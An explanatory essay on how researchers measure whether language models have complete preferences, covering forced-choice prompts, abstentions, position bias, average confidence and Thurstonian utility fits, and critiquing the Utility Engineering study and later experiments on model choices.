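# Forced choice, abstention and neutral options in measuring whether language models have complete preferences

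## What completeness means and how a model is asked for its preferences

An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent strictly prefers one or is indifferent between them. Economists usually assume completeness when they model people, and AI researchers have begun to test for it in large language models. Researchers usually describe two outcomes, ask the model which one it prefers, and repeat this for many pairs. Many of the answers are clear, but a model may also pick whichever option comes first, say it has no preference, decline to answer, or change its answer when asked the same question again. How complete its preferences appear depends heavily on how the researcher treats these answers.

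### Preference, indifference and gaps

Most formal treatments start from one relation, "at least as good as" (in symbols, A ≽ B), and build the rest out of it. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006):

- The agent strictly prefers A to B, or A ≻ B, if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not.
- The agent is indifferent, or A ∼ B, if A ≽ B and B ≽ A both hold. It ranks the two as exactly equal.
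- Preferences are complete if, for every A and B, at least one of A ≽ B and B ≽ A holds.
- Preferences are transitive if A ≽ B and B ≽ C together imply A ≽ C.

An agent's preferences are complete if, for every pair of options A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A holds. A pair for which neither holds is a preferential gap, or gap for short (many philosophers call this incomparability). The agent neither prefers one option to the other nor ranks them equal.

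Suppose a graduate has two job offers, a well-paid post at an insurance company and a more interesting one at a museum, and prefers neither. The insurer then raises its offer by 100 dollars a year. If she had ranked the jobs as exactly equal, any improvement to one would make her prefer it, so she would now choose the insurer. Most people in her place would still be torn, which is the classic sign of a gap in their preferences.

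Suppose A is the insurance job, B is the museum job and A+ is the improved insurance job. She prefers A+ to A. If she were indifferent between A and B (A ∼ B), transitivity would require her to prefer A+ to B (A+ ≻ B). She does not, so she is not indifferent between A and B. She also strictly prefers neither, so the only remaining possibility is a gap. Ruth Chang named this the Small Improvement Argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Joseph Raz made a version about careers in law and music, and Duncan Luce had already published one about preferences in 1958, which he credited to Howard Raiffa.

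Not everyone accepts the conclusion. The graduate may have a complete ranking but not have worked out what it is. Or "at least as good as" may be vague, like "bald", so that it is indeterminate whether one job is better than, worse than or exactly as good as the other. John Broome is the best-known defender of the vagueness reading.

A more mundane worry is that she may not notice small differences. Suppose she notices a difference only when it is worth more than 80 dollars to her, and the museum job is worth 50 dollars more to her than the insurance job. She notices a raise of 100 dollars, but that raise makes the insurance job only 50 dollars better than the museum job, which is too little for her to notice. She then seems to have a gap in her preferences when she doesn't. But anyone who notices 100 dollars has a threshold below 100, so if the threshold is fixed, a raise of 200 must settle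 the choice. If she is still torn at 200, or at 2,000, a fixed threshold of this kind can't be the reason.

Mandler (2025) gives a more general criterion, under which an agent is indifferent between two options when exactly the same options are better than each of them and exactly the same options are worse. The raise is one application of this criterion. The insurance job with the raise is better than the original insurance job but not better than the museum job, so the agent is not indifferent between the original insurance job and the museum job.

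Whether a gap in preferences is a failure of rationality is a separate question. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, report that von Neumann and Morgenstern, who founded the theory, thought it "very dubious" that completeness was an appropriate idealisation. They also report that Robert Aumann, who worked out the theory without the axiom in 1962, found it "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

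### One utility function or several

Researchers often summarise preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number to each option so that A ≻ B exactly when A's number is higher. With finitely many options, complete and transitive preferences always have such a function. One way to build it is to count, for each option, the options that it is at least as good as. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as, so A's count is no smaller. If A ≻ B, A's count is strictly larger, because it includes A itself and B's count does not.

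Completeness is what makes the numbers readable in the other direction. If A has the higher number, B ≽ A cannot hold, and completeness then leaves A ≻ B as the only possibility. (Only the order of the numbers means anything here; any rescaling that keeps the order will do equally well.)

That last step fails when the ranking has a gap. Given any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so a single function cannot represent a pair in which neither option is better and the two are not equally good. A set of functions can represent such a pair if we require unanimity: A ≽ B if and only if every function in the set gives A at least as high a number as B. A is strictly better if, in addition, at least one function gives it a higher number. There is a gap if one function gives A the higher number and another gives B the higher number. Evren and Ok showed that every transitive ranking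 in which each option is at least as good as itself can be represented this way, and *Partial representations of orderings* (2024) starts from that result.

The graduate might have two functions, one that gives most weight to pay and one that gives most weight to interest. The first scores the insurance job 10 and the museum job 6, while the second scores them 4 and 9. The functions rank the jobs in opposite orders, so neither job is better. Adding 0.1 to both insurance scores for the raise leaves both rankings unchanged, so the raise doesn't make the insurance job better than the museum job. If a researcher averaged the two functions, the museum job would come out ahead by 7.5 to 7, which would give the graduate a preference she doesn't have. A single function can still get every real strict preference right, but it adds others.

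The same idea applies to gambles, with expected utilities instead of plain numbers. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) describes two versions. In Aumann's, the agent knows the odds but has several utility functions, and ranks two gambles only if all the functions agree on the ranking. In Truman Bewley's, the agent has one utility function but several estimates of the odds, and all the estimates must give the same ranking. For example, someone who can't choose between two insurance policies may be unsure how much risk she can bear (Aumann) or how likely she is to fall ill (Bewley).

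### Putting the question to a model

A pairwise question starts from a template. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) presented two outcomes as Option A and Option B, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and told the model to respond with only "A" or "B". Each outcome was described in a short sentence, such as one in which the model receives a pet parrot or one in which AIs gain the legal right to own property. The answers are stated preferences, since the model only names an option and the outcome it picks is not carried out.

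The model then computes a score for every fragment of text that could come next, among them the letters A and B. Software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one fragment at random. A setting called temperature governs how random the draw is: the software divides all the scores by the temperature T before it converts them. If the score for "A" exceeds the score for "B" by d, and nothing else has a real chance, the probability of "A" is

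P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)).

Take a slight lean, d = 0.4. At a temperature of 1 the model answers "A" about 60% of the time, and at 0.2 about 88% of the time. At temperature zero the software always takes the top-scoring letter, so the answer is "A" on practically every draw. The model's scores are identical in all three cases. A researcher who asks at temperature zero will therefore see a firm answer where the underlying lean is faint. (For models that write out some reasoning before they answer, the randomness also enters through the reasoning, and the formula no longer describes the whole process.)

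Because single draws are random, researchers repeat the question and count the answers. Small counts can mislead, because a model that is evenly split between two options will produce a result of 7 to 3 or more lopsided in about a third of runs of ten draws.

Researchers also ask each question twice with the two options exchanged, and average. This is order swapping, also called counterbalancing. For outcomes x and y the choice frequency is

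f(x over y) = ½ [P(x chosen when x comes first) + P(x chosen when x comes second)].

If the model chooses the parrot in 9 of 10 draws when it is Option A and in 7 of 10 when it is Option B, the parrot's choice frequency is 0.8. Mazeika and colleagues pooled counts across both orders in this way.

Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, define a preference as an attraction that stays stable over a reasonable span of time and through irrelevant changes in context. Swapping the order of two outcomes is such a change, so it should not alter which one is preferred. People fail this standard too. Cailloux and Destercke describe an experiment by Tversky and colleagues in which 48% of subjects chose a full clean-up of a polluted beach over a cheaper partial one when asked to pick between them. When subjects were instead asked what value would make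 the two programmes equally good, only 12% gave answers that favoured the full clean-up. Cailloux and Destercke conclude that many people have no clear preference in such cases.

### Five kinds of reply

Put the parrot question to a model many times, in both orders, and the replies may take any of these forms:

- A choice that follows the content. The model picks the parrot, whether the parrot is Option A or Option B.
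- A choice that follows the position. The model tends towards one letter regardless of what stands behind it. If it gives the same letter in both orders whatever the options say, it has a position lock.
- A neutral option. Some prompts offer an answer such as "no preference", "equal" or "depends", and the model takes it.
- A refusal. The prompt offered no way to decline and the model declines all the same, for instance by replying that as an AI it has no preferences.
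- Choices that vary from draw to draw. With the order fixed, the model picks the parrot six times and the property rights four times.

Neutral answers and refusals both count as abstentions, since neither picks a side. A researcher can recognise an abstention from a single reply, but has to present the options in both orders to tell whether a choice follows content or position, and sample repeatedly to see whether it varies. Choice frequencies averaged over both orders can hide the difference between a model locked to one position and a model that picks at random, because both end up at 0.5.

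None of the five has an obvious meaning, and variation is the oldest puzzle among them. Tversky observed in 1969 that people who face the same choice again often choose differently, and he attributed this to momentary fluctuation in how they evaluate the options. On that account, people may have a complete ranking, with noise affecting their choices. Leonard Savage was more hesitant. *Incomplete Variational Preferences* (Chambers, Melkonyan and Quiggin, 2017) quotes a passage in which he wrote that we may be reluctant to count "indecision or vacillation" as indifference.

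### No answer for a gap

A forced-choice question accepts only "A" or "B", so an agent can report a preference for either option but not a gap in its preferences. An agent with a gap must still respond, and any response already has another meaning. If it chooses at random, it looks indifferent or noisy. If it follows a fixed rule of thumb, it appears to have a strict preference. It can also fall back on a habit, such as taking the first option, or break the rules and refuse.

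Asking for a single choice from each menu also hides exact ties. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people pick as many gift-card bundles as they liked from each menu, and used payments to discourage them from including bundles they thought worse. Of these people, 100 chose almost as if maximising a utility function, and 83% of those 100 had at least one tie between different bundles. The analysis assumes that each person has a complete ranking, so it distinguishes ties from strict preferences but does not account for gaps in the ranking.

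Nielsen and Rigotti tested directly for gaps in people's preferences. Their subjects compared gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. They could rank the two gambles, report indifference, or say that they did not know. Their payment depended on what their rankings predicted they would choose in a further question, so a subject who couldn't rank a pair had reason to skip it rather than let a guess affect the prediction. In the main sample, 39% of subjects left at least one pair unranked, though this happened in only about 3% of comparisons. When the same subjects had to choose between the gambles in each pair, violations of transitivity became far more common, and gaps and ties accounted for about a third of them. Between the two formats, 95% of subjects reversed at least one strict preference.

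Some of those reversals are surely slips, but they clustered on the questions that other subjects had most often declined to rank, as one would expect if a good share of the reversals came from gaps. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that gaps are rare in simple experiments, so forced choices there approximate people's tastes well enough. It is less clear that this conclusion extends to language models. The share of people who reported a gap rose to 76% when the options became more complex and ambiguous, and comparing a parrot with a change in property law is stranger than comparing two sums of money.

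A missing preference is hardest to detect when the model chooses by a fixed rule of thumb. It then gives the same answer in both orders and on every draw, so its choice frequencies look the same as those from a strict preference. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Under that definition there is no difference to detect, and an agent that always chooses cannot have incomplete preferences. A fair objection is that the people who skipped questions in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment could choose when they had to but, given the option, asked the experimenters not to infer a preference from their choice.

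## Forced choice and the confusion of decisiveness with completeness

In early 2025, Mazeika and colleagues reported that language models' preferences become more complete as the models become more capable. They asked only forced-choice questions and inferred completeness from how firmly the models chose. This inference is weak because an agent with complete preferences may choose at random, and an agent with gaps in its preferences may choose the same way every time.

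### The design of the study

Mazeika and colleagues compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some describe the model itself receiving or doing something, such as getting a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or spending an hour on an essay about Hume. Others concern the wider world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid impact. The researchers presented pairs of these outcomes to 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so "the largest models" in the results are well behind today's.

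Each prompt opens with the line "The following two options describe observations about the state of the world" and then asks the A/B question. The researchers sent each prompt ten times in each order at a temperature of 1, for 20 answers per pair. Each choice frequency is therefore a multiple of 0.05.

Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about. Mazeika and colleagues used 8,965 of them, or about 7%, according to the later version of their study, presented at the NeurIPS conference. Their software first fitted a provisional ranking to a random selection of pairs. It then kept adding pairs whose outcomes were close together in that ranking and had appeared in few comparisons. The researchers tested the finished ranking on a separate random sample of pairs.

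### From choices to scores

They turned the answers into a ranking with a random utility model, which gives each outcome a score plus random noise and predicts how often the agent will choose it. Their model is Thurstonian, meaning the noise follows a bell curve. Each outcome x has an average score μx and a variance σx², which measures how much the score fluctuates from one question to the next. In the model, the agent chooses whichever outcome has the higher score at that moment.

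If the two scores fluctuate independently, their difference also follows a bell curve, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy². The agent chooses x whenever the difference is above zero, which gives

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable (mean 0, variance 1) falls below z. Suppose a parrot has an average score of 1, a kayak has an average score of 0, and both variances are 1. The difference in means is 1 and the square root of 2 is about 1.41, so the ratio is about 0.71. Φ(0.71) is about 0.76, so the model predicts that the agent picks the parrot about 76% of the time.

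If both variances fall to 0.25 and the means stay the same, the ratio becomes 1.41 and the prediction rises to 92%. The agent ranks the parrot above the kayak by the same margin as before, but it chooses the parrot more often because its scores fluctuate less.

The software adjusts all the means and variances until the predicted frequencies are as close as possible to the observed ones. Mazeika and colleagues then check the fit on the separate sample by counting how often the outcome with the higher mean is also the one the language model chose more often. For GPT-4o, they report 92.0%.

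### What the study counts as completeness

Mazeika and colleagues define completeness in the usual way, with indifference allowed, but they measure a different quantity, which they call average confidence. For each pair, they take the larger of the two choice frequencies, and they average these over all pairs. A pair that splits 18 to 2 contributes 0.9, and a pair that splits 10 to 10 contributes 0.5, the lowest possible value. Average confidence therefore measures decisiveness, or how far a model's choice frequencies lie from 50-50 on average.

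More capable models had higher average confidence, which had a correlation of 0.87 with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the trend as "a form of emerging completeness", though they add that "it remains unclear whether the resulting preferences are coherent or merely random arrangements".

The NeurIPS version keeps both the interpretation and the caveat. It moves the plots of average confidence and transitivity to an appendix, explains how the researchers calculated average confidence, and adds a baseline that answers at random. Mazeika and colleagues also now make a bolder claim about the results as a whole, writing that they have established "for the first time" that language models have meaningful values in a decision-theoretic sense.

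Under the definition of completeness, indifference between two options counts just as much as a strict preference for one of them. But each case of indifference lowers average confidence, which is used to measure completeness. Mazeika and colleagues also describe becoming "less indifferent" as a sign of completeness, which their own definition doesn't support.

Their explanation of order effects adds to the confusion of decisiveness with completeness. They argue that a model which answers "A" in both orders is expressing indifference. If so, a small model that does this for most pairs already has complete preferences over those pairs. The rise in average confidence as models grow and do this less often would then reflect strict preferences replacing ties, rather than preferences becoming more complete.

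On a more charitable reading of the trend, small models may waver because they have no settled attitude, and the firmer answers of larger models mean that these gaps in their preferences are closing. This hypothesis is reasonable, but average confidence can't confirm it, because a choice frequency near 0.5 is equally consistent with a gap and with indifference. The hypothesis also conflicts with the idea that position-driven answers express indifference, at least for the pairs where the small models gave such answers.

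An average also conceals how the pairs differ. GPT-4o's average confidence was 90.3%. A model would score 90% if it split 18 to 2 on every pair, and it would also score 90% if it split 20 to 0 on four-fifths of the pairs and 10 to 10 on the rest. In the second case a fifth of the pairs are candidates for gaps, and the average gives no hint of them. (It also depends on which pairs go into it. A sample with many close calls will produce a lower figure than a random sample from the same model.)

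Temperature also affects decisiveness, because at a lower setting a model with a slight preference chooses the same option more consistently. Measuring completeness by average confidence would therefore imply that lowering the temperature makes the model's preferences more complete. Mazeika and colleagues tested several temperatures on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and found that the average scores of the outcomes hardly changed, with correlations above 0.99. This suggests that the order of the outcomes is stable, but decisiveness can change a great deal while the order stays the same.

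### Two agents that the measure gets wrong

An agent that is indifferent between all 500 outcomes has complete preferences, since it ranks every pair as exactly equal. A utility function that gives every outcome the same number represents those preferences perfectly. When forced to choose, the agent tosses a coin, so its choice frequencies are all close to 0.5 and its average confidence is about as low as it can be.

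The measured value would be slightly above 0.5, because 20 coin tosses rarely split evenly. On average, the larger side gets 58.8% of the tosses. The random baseline in the NeurIPS version answers "A" or "B" with equal probability, and Mazeika and colleagues report an average confidence of 58.7% for it. They use it to show what answers look like without coherent preferences. But an agent with complete and perfectly coherent preferences would give the same answers if it were indifferent between all these outcomes and tossed a coin each time. If it always answered "A" instead, every pair would split exactly 10 to 10, and its average confidence would drop to 0.5 without any change in its preferences.

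The opposite case is an agent with many gaps and a habit for dealing with them. One example is the graduate with two utility functions, one for pay and one for interest, who has a gap wherever the two functions rank a pair of jobs differently. Suppose that she must pick one job from every pair, that no two jobs pay the same, and that she takes the better-paid job whenever she has a gap.

She picks the better-paid job every time, because both functions rank it higher when they agree and her habit is to choose it when they disagree. Her average confidence is 1, her choices contain no cycles, and a single utility function, pay, predicts all of them. Yet her preferences have a gap wherever the better-paid job is the duller one, which could easily be half of all pairs.

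If she could reply "neither" or "I can't say", she would do so for the pairs where she is torn. Someone who simply preferred money would have no reason to, so the two differ even if a definition of preference by choice counts both as simply preferring money.

High confidence is still informative about individual pairs. If a model picks the parrot over the kayak 20 times out of 20, in both orders, it is not choosing at random or by the options' position, and a strict preference is often the simplest explanation. Low confidence is much less informative, because indifference, a gap in the model's preferences and a weak but very noisy preference can all produce it.

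### What the absence of cycles adds

Mazeika and colleagues did not rely on decisiveness alone. They worried about "random arrangements" because a model might choose firmly within each pair even though its choices do not fit together. For instance, an agent could toss a coin once for each pair and stick to the result forever. Its average confidence would be 1. But the three pairwise choices among any three outcomes can turn out in eight ways, and two of these are cycles, in which the agent chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x, or the reverse. About a quarter of all triples would therefore be cyclic.

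Cycles in the models' answers were much rarer than that. In sampled triples, the share of cycles fell as capability rose, to below 1% in the largest models. The NeurIPS version gives figures for GPT-4o and the random baseline as logarithms. If these are base 10, like those in the accompanying plot, they correspond to about 2.5% for GPT-4o and 33% for the baseline.

(Even this comparison depends on what a researcher does with unclear answers. An agent that tosses coins will split 10 to 10 on about 18% of pairs. If a tie prevents a triple from counting as a cycle, coin tossing produces cycles in about 14% of triples, and if a tie can count in either direction, the figure is about 40%.)

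The low rate of cycles and the good fit of the utility model are strong evidence that the choices of capable models aren't arbitrary. They also count against some ways of settling gaps in preference. Suppose the graduate settled hard cases by alphabetical order instead of pay. She would take the insurance job over the museum job, and the museum job over the "raised-salary insurance job". But she would take the raised-salary insurance job over the ordinary insurance job, because she prefers it. Those three choices form a cycle. If she chose this way often, the transitivity test would detect the pattern.

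Looking for cycles would not reveal gaps in someone's preferences between jobs if she settled the hard cases by pay, because pay is itself a ranking. The same would be true of a language model that settled hard cases by picking whichever outcome helps more people, provided that this never contradicted its actual preferences. Few cycles therefore mean either that a model has no gaps or that it settles them in an orderly way. The second explanation seems plausible, since developers train models to give consistent answers.

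### Why a good fit cannot reveal a gap

A Thurstonian model gives every outcome a single average score. Any two scores can be compared, so the resulting ranking is complete regardless of the answers used to fit the model.

The data cannot show whether a model's preferences are complete, because every recorded answer is a choice. Mazeika and colleagues describe preferences as a network in which an arrow from one outcome to another stands for a strict preference. In principle, they write, an agent might not decide for every pair, and the result would be "preferential gaps or missing edges". But indifference would also leave out an arrow, and in a forced-choice experiment every pair the researchers ask about produces an answer. The only pairs without data are those they never asked about. An optional last step fills in some of these with the fitted model's predictions, where it is confident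 enough.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that goodness of fit can distinguish random data from data generated by a utility function, because random choices are very unlikely to be even approximately transitive over a large set of outcomes. They are right, and their utility model predicted the random baseline's choices only 50.3% of the time. But an agent with several utility functions and a consistent habit of choosing has incomplete preferences even though its choices aren't random. The graduate who settles everything by pay, for example, would get a fit of 100%.

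Gaps can sometimes make the fit worse. Suppose the graduate consults one of her two functions at random each time. She then splits evenly between the insurance job and the museum job, and still does after the insurer's small raise. But she always chooses the insurance job with the raise over the same job without it. No Thurstonian model can reproduce this pattern, because the two even splits require all three options to have the same average score, and the model would then predict an even split for the third pair too.

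A researcher who looked only at overall accuracy would probably miss this. Accuracy depends only on which outcome won, so an 11 to 9 split counts the same as a 20 to 0 split. When an agent is evenly torn between the options in each pair, about 82% of pairs will still have a winner by chance, and the utility model will predict roughly half of those winners correctly. Its errors will look just like errors from noise. The 8% of predictions that were wrong for GPT-4o could include gaps, ties, noise or real cycles in any proportion, and the other 92% could include gaps where GPT-4o chooses by habit.

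Looking inside the models doesn't avoid the problem. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's internal activity, to predict each outcome's average score and variance. The probes were close to chance in a small model with about a billion parameters but did much better in large ones, where their accuracy approached that of the directly fitted scores. This suggests that the large models represent something like a score for each outcome. But the researchers trained the probes on the same forced choices and to predict only one score per outcome. Such a probe would find the graduate's pay function but not the other one.

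### Do forced answers mean anything?

Some critics doubt that such answers measure preferences at all. A person who gets one of these questions might think its premise is flawed, or might want neither option, and then pick one because the instructions require it. Her answer could have almost no connection with what she would do if she really faced the choice. The same may be true of a language model.

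The standard defence of forced choice is that it is an ordinary method. Mazeika and colleagues point to its use in experiments on bargaining and fairness. Indifferent participants in such experiments still have to pick something, and may always take the first option or choose at random. Averaging over both orders of the options turns either approach into a 50-50 split, and a random utility model then gives the two outcomes equal scores. On this view, the method handles indifference correctly.

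This is a sound defence of how the method treats indifference, but it has no bearing on gaps. It assumes that anyone who prefers neither option must be indifferent between them, which is what completeness asserts. An agent with a gap that tosses a coin also produces a 50-50 split, and the random utility model gives those two outcomes equal scores as well. The method cannot test for completeness because it assumes completeness when interpreting the answers.

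Defenders can also point out that meaningless answers would be unlikely to fit a utility function so well. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, introduced typing errors, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and placed the questions after long stretches of unrelated programming work. The scores from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained highly correlated across these variations. Critics can accept that the answers are not meaningless but reply that the results show consistency within one narrow kind of question, since every variation still asked the model to pick one of two described outcomes.

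The test that comes closest to answering the critics used open-ended questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire if it could save only one. The researchers compared the replies with scores from forced choices between the same paintings. The largest models named the highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time. With many paintings to choose from, that is far better than guessing, which suggests that the scores reflect more than the A/B format. But the questions were hypothetical, and a model can presumably recognise that. It might behave differently as an agent acting on real files or real money.

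How a model interprets the question is also unclear. The prompt presents the options as observations about the world, without specifying that choosing one outcome means giving up the other. A model could treat them as two pieces of news and pick the news it prefers. In the NeurIPS version, Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty, which is that the prompt doesn't specify the initial state of the world. A model that already believes cancer has been cured may give a low score to the observation that it has been cured. They report that this causes little distortion in practice.

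Even if forced answers perfectly predicted what a model does when it must pick one of two options, they could still be a poor guide to what it does when it is free to pick neither. An agent with real responsibilities can often leave things as they are, ask its user or put off the decision. If its preferences have gaps, these are the situations where the gaps would affect what it does, and the A/B prompt excludes all of them.

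## When the answer follows the position of the option

Some models answer forced-choice questions with the same letter whatever outcome it stands for, so their answers split evenly between the two outcomes when the order of the options is swapped. A model might do this because it is indifferent, because it is torn between the outcomes, or because it has a preference but an even stronger habit of answering "A".

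### "Always pick A" as a sign of indifference

Mazeika and colleagues found this behaviour even in the strongest models they tested, though it was less common in larger models. For two of the models, they randomly sampled five pairs without a clear winner. GPT-4o often leaned towards "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly towards "B". In an appendix on order effects, they defend their view that such a model is expressing indifference and using the letter only as a placeholder.

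Their main evidence comes from utility models that they fitted to the answers of many language models, with and without averaging over the two orders. Averaging markedly improved predictions of choices that were not used in the fitting.

Mazeika and colleagues also give an example from GPT-4o. Asked to choose between 3,000 dollars and a car, it answers "A" in both orders, so it takes whichever option comes first. In both orders, it takes the money when the sum is 10,000 dollars and the car when the sum is 1,000 dollars, so it evidently follows the content when one option is clearly better. They conclude that the fixed "A" at 3,000 dollars expresses indifference.

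This is good evidence that a model whose answers follow the position of the option on some pairs can still give meaningful answers on other pairs. It is much weaker evidence that the model is indifferent between the options when its answers follow position.

### Why gaps and biases fit the same evidence

Suppose a model always answers "A" when a researcher asks about a parrot and a kayak. Without averaging, the data contain a unanimous choice that depends only on which outcome the researcher happened to list first, and no score for the parrot or the kayak can predict that. Averaging replaces it with an even split, and the predictions improve. For this to happen, the letter only has to carry no information about how the model ranks the two outcomes. That holds if the model is indifferent. It also holds if the model has a gap and a habit for dealing with it, or if a bias towards "A" drowns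 out a real preference. (In the last case the even split is wrong as well, but a unanimous choice of the wrong outcome is worse.)

The car example has the same problem. If GPT-4o prefers more money to less, transitivity allows it to be indifferent between the car and at most one sum of money, and 3,000 dollars would have to be exactly that sum. An agent with a gap could have one between the car and every sum from, say, 2,000 to 6,000 dollars, and answer "A" throughout that range. An agent with a bias could prefer the car to 3,000 dollars, but less strongly than it leans towards "A". At 1,000 and 10,000 dollars, its preference would be strong enough to outweigh the lean. All three agents answer "A" in both orders at 3,000 dollars and follow the content at the other two amounts. Raising the offer to 3,100 dollars would do more to separate the indifferent agent from the one with a gap. Mazeika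 and colleagues write that GPT-4o has "a lack of strong opinion on intermediate trade-offs", which describes a weak or missing preference at least as well as an exact tie.

Any agent should be indifferent between two identical options. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between two investment portfolios with the same returns and risk. They scored each model from 0, if it always gave the same letter, to 1, if it gave both letters equally often. GPT-4o scored 0.009, which means that it gave one letter about 99.5% of the time. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1.

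Models therefore do settle on a letter when they have no preference between the options, as Mazeika and colleagues suppose. But their argument depends on the converse, that a model which settles on a letter has no preference between the options, and experiments with identical options can't test that.

### A locked model and a balanced one get the same score

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, wrote 18 dilemmas, many of them about the workplace, that set two values against each other, such as loyalty and fairness or candour and care. They designed the dilemmas so that no law or safety rule would force an answer. In July 2026 they gave the dilemmas in Korean to nine models from five companies and required a single letter in reply. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times, 20 times with the options in each order.

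They summarised the answers with an index that they call extremity. If P is the share of the 40 answers that chose one particular side of a dilemma, then

extremity = the mean of 2|P − 0.5| over the 18 dilemmas.

Extremity is 1 if the model always chooses the same side of each dilemma, and 0 if its choices split evenly on every dilemma. It is a rescaled version of the average confidence reported by Mazeika and colleagues, which equals ½(1 + extremity). GPT-4o's average confidence of 90.3% in their study corresponds to an extremity of 0.81.

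The index can mislead when a model's answer follows the position of the option. On a dilemma that set fairness against the aggregate good, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 20 times in each order, and therefore chose each side 20 times. Its P is exactly 0.5, and the dilemma adds nothing to its extremity. A model that weighed the two sides and found them evenly balanced would have the same P. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the researchers swapped the options, and chose the same side 93% of the time.

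To detect such cases, Won and colleagues count a dilemma as locked if the same letter has the majority in both orders. An exact tie in either order doesn't count. The nine models differed widely:

| Model | Extremity | Locked dilemmas (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 4 |
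| Claude Fable 5 | 0.79 | 3 |
| Grok-3 | 0.79 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 0 |

The share of locked dilemmas correlates with extremity at −0.986, but Won and colleagues warn that most of this correlation follows from the definitions. A fully locked dilemma has P = 0.5 and adds nothing to extremity, and any other dilemma adds at most 1, so a model that locks on a share L of the dilemmas can't have an extremity much above 1 − L. For Opus 4.8, this ceiling is 0.39 and the actual extremity is 0.34. All the models except DeepSeek reach between 82% and 100% of their ceilings, and points that close to a falling line are bound to have a correlation near −1. (DeepSeek slightly exceeds its ceiling of zero because it answered "B" on 95% of draws, not all.) The correlation barely changes if one leaves out DeepSeek or all the Anthropic models, as one would expect if it comes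 from arithmetic.

DeepSeek's extremity score was 0.064, which looks much more like a habit of picking one letter than like random choice. A model that tossed a fair coin for each of its 40 answers would score about 0.125, and one that ignored the content and answered "B" 95% of the time would score about 0.051.

Opus 4.8 had an extremity of 0.17 on the 11 dilemmas where it was locked and 0.62 on the other seven. Sonnet 5 had 0.09 on its nine locked dilemmas and 0.87 on the rest. Both models choose quite firmly on some dilemmas and by letter on others, but a single average would make their preferences look weak on every dilemma.

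Position bias affects comparisons between models less. A model fully locked to one position scores 0.5, so if two models' scores for a dilemma are clearly on opposite sides of 0.5, both models must be responding to its content. Grok-3 and GPT-5.5 were on opposite sides for ten of the 18 dilemmas, each scoring more than 0.1 away from 0.5.

### How many locks chance produces

A model that tosses a coin for every answer will sometimes look locked, so a count of locked dilemmas needs a baseline. Won and colleagues derive one as follows. With 20 draws in one order, the chance of an exact 10 to 10 tie is 0.176. The remaining 0.824 divides equally between a majority for "A" and a majority for "B", so each has a probability of 0.412. The dilemma counts as locked if "A" has the majority in both orders or "B" has the majority in both orders. The probability of that is

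0.412² + 0.412² = 2 × 0.412² = 0.339.

Over 18 dilemmas, this gives about six apparent locks for a model that answers at random and has no letter habit. DeepSeek's 18 are far above that chance level. Opus 4.8's 11 are also above it, since random answers would produce 11 or more only about 1.7% of the time. Sonnet 5's nine are not clearly above it, because random answers would produce at least nine about 12% of the time, and Won and colleagues treat its lock as undetermined. The other six models fall below the chance level. A model with firm preferences changes its letter whenever the options change places, so it has fewer locks than a model that answers at random.

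The 1.7% figure for Opus 4.8 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers tested nine models. But counting majorities ignores how lopsided the answers were. On the fairness dilemma, Opus 4.8 answered "B" 40 times out of 40, which coin tossing would produce about once in a trillion attempts, so that lock is certainly real. Won and colleagues acknowledge that an exact test for each dilemma would be sharper than the majority rule.

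The floor distinguishes a model that favors one option letter from a model that chooses at random. It doesn't show whether the model that favors a letter is indifferent between the options, because an indifferent model might pick by letter instead of randomly, as Mazeika and colleagues propose.

### The effect of access path and reasoning

If locks reflected a model's settled attitude to the dilemmas, they should persist when the researcher accesses the same model in another way. Won and colleagues tested this with the three models that had the lowest extremity. The two Claude models had originally answered through a command-line client, which adds its own instructions to the prompt. The researchers put the same questions through the raw API, the interface developers use to send prompts directly, then repeated this with reasoning enabled so that the model could work through the dilemma before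 answering.

| Model | Measure | Original client | Raw API | Reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Extremity | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Opus 4.8 | Locked share | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Sonnet 5 | Extremity | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Sonnet 5 | Locked share | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Extremity | 0.06 | – | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Locked share | 1.00 | – | 0.22 |

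(DeepSeek's model returns nothing through the raw API without a budget for reasoning, so it has no middle figure. Opus 4.8 also refused about a tenth of the questions there, and the researchers excluded those draws.)

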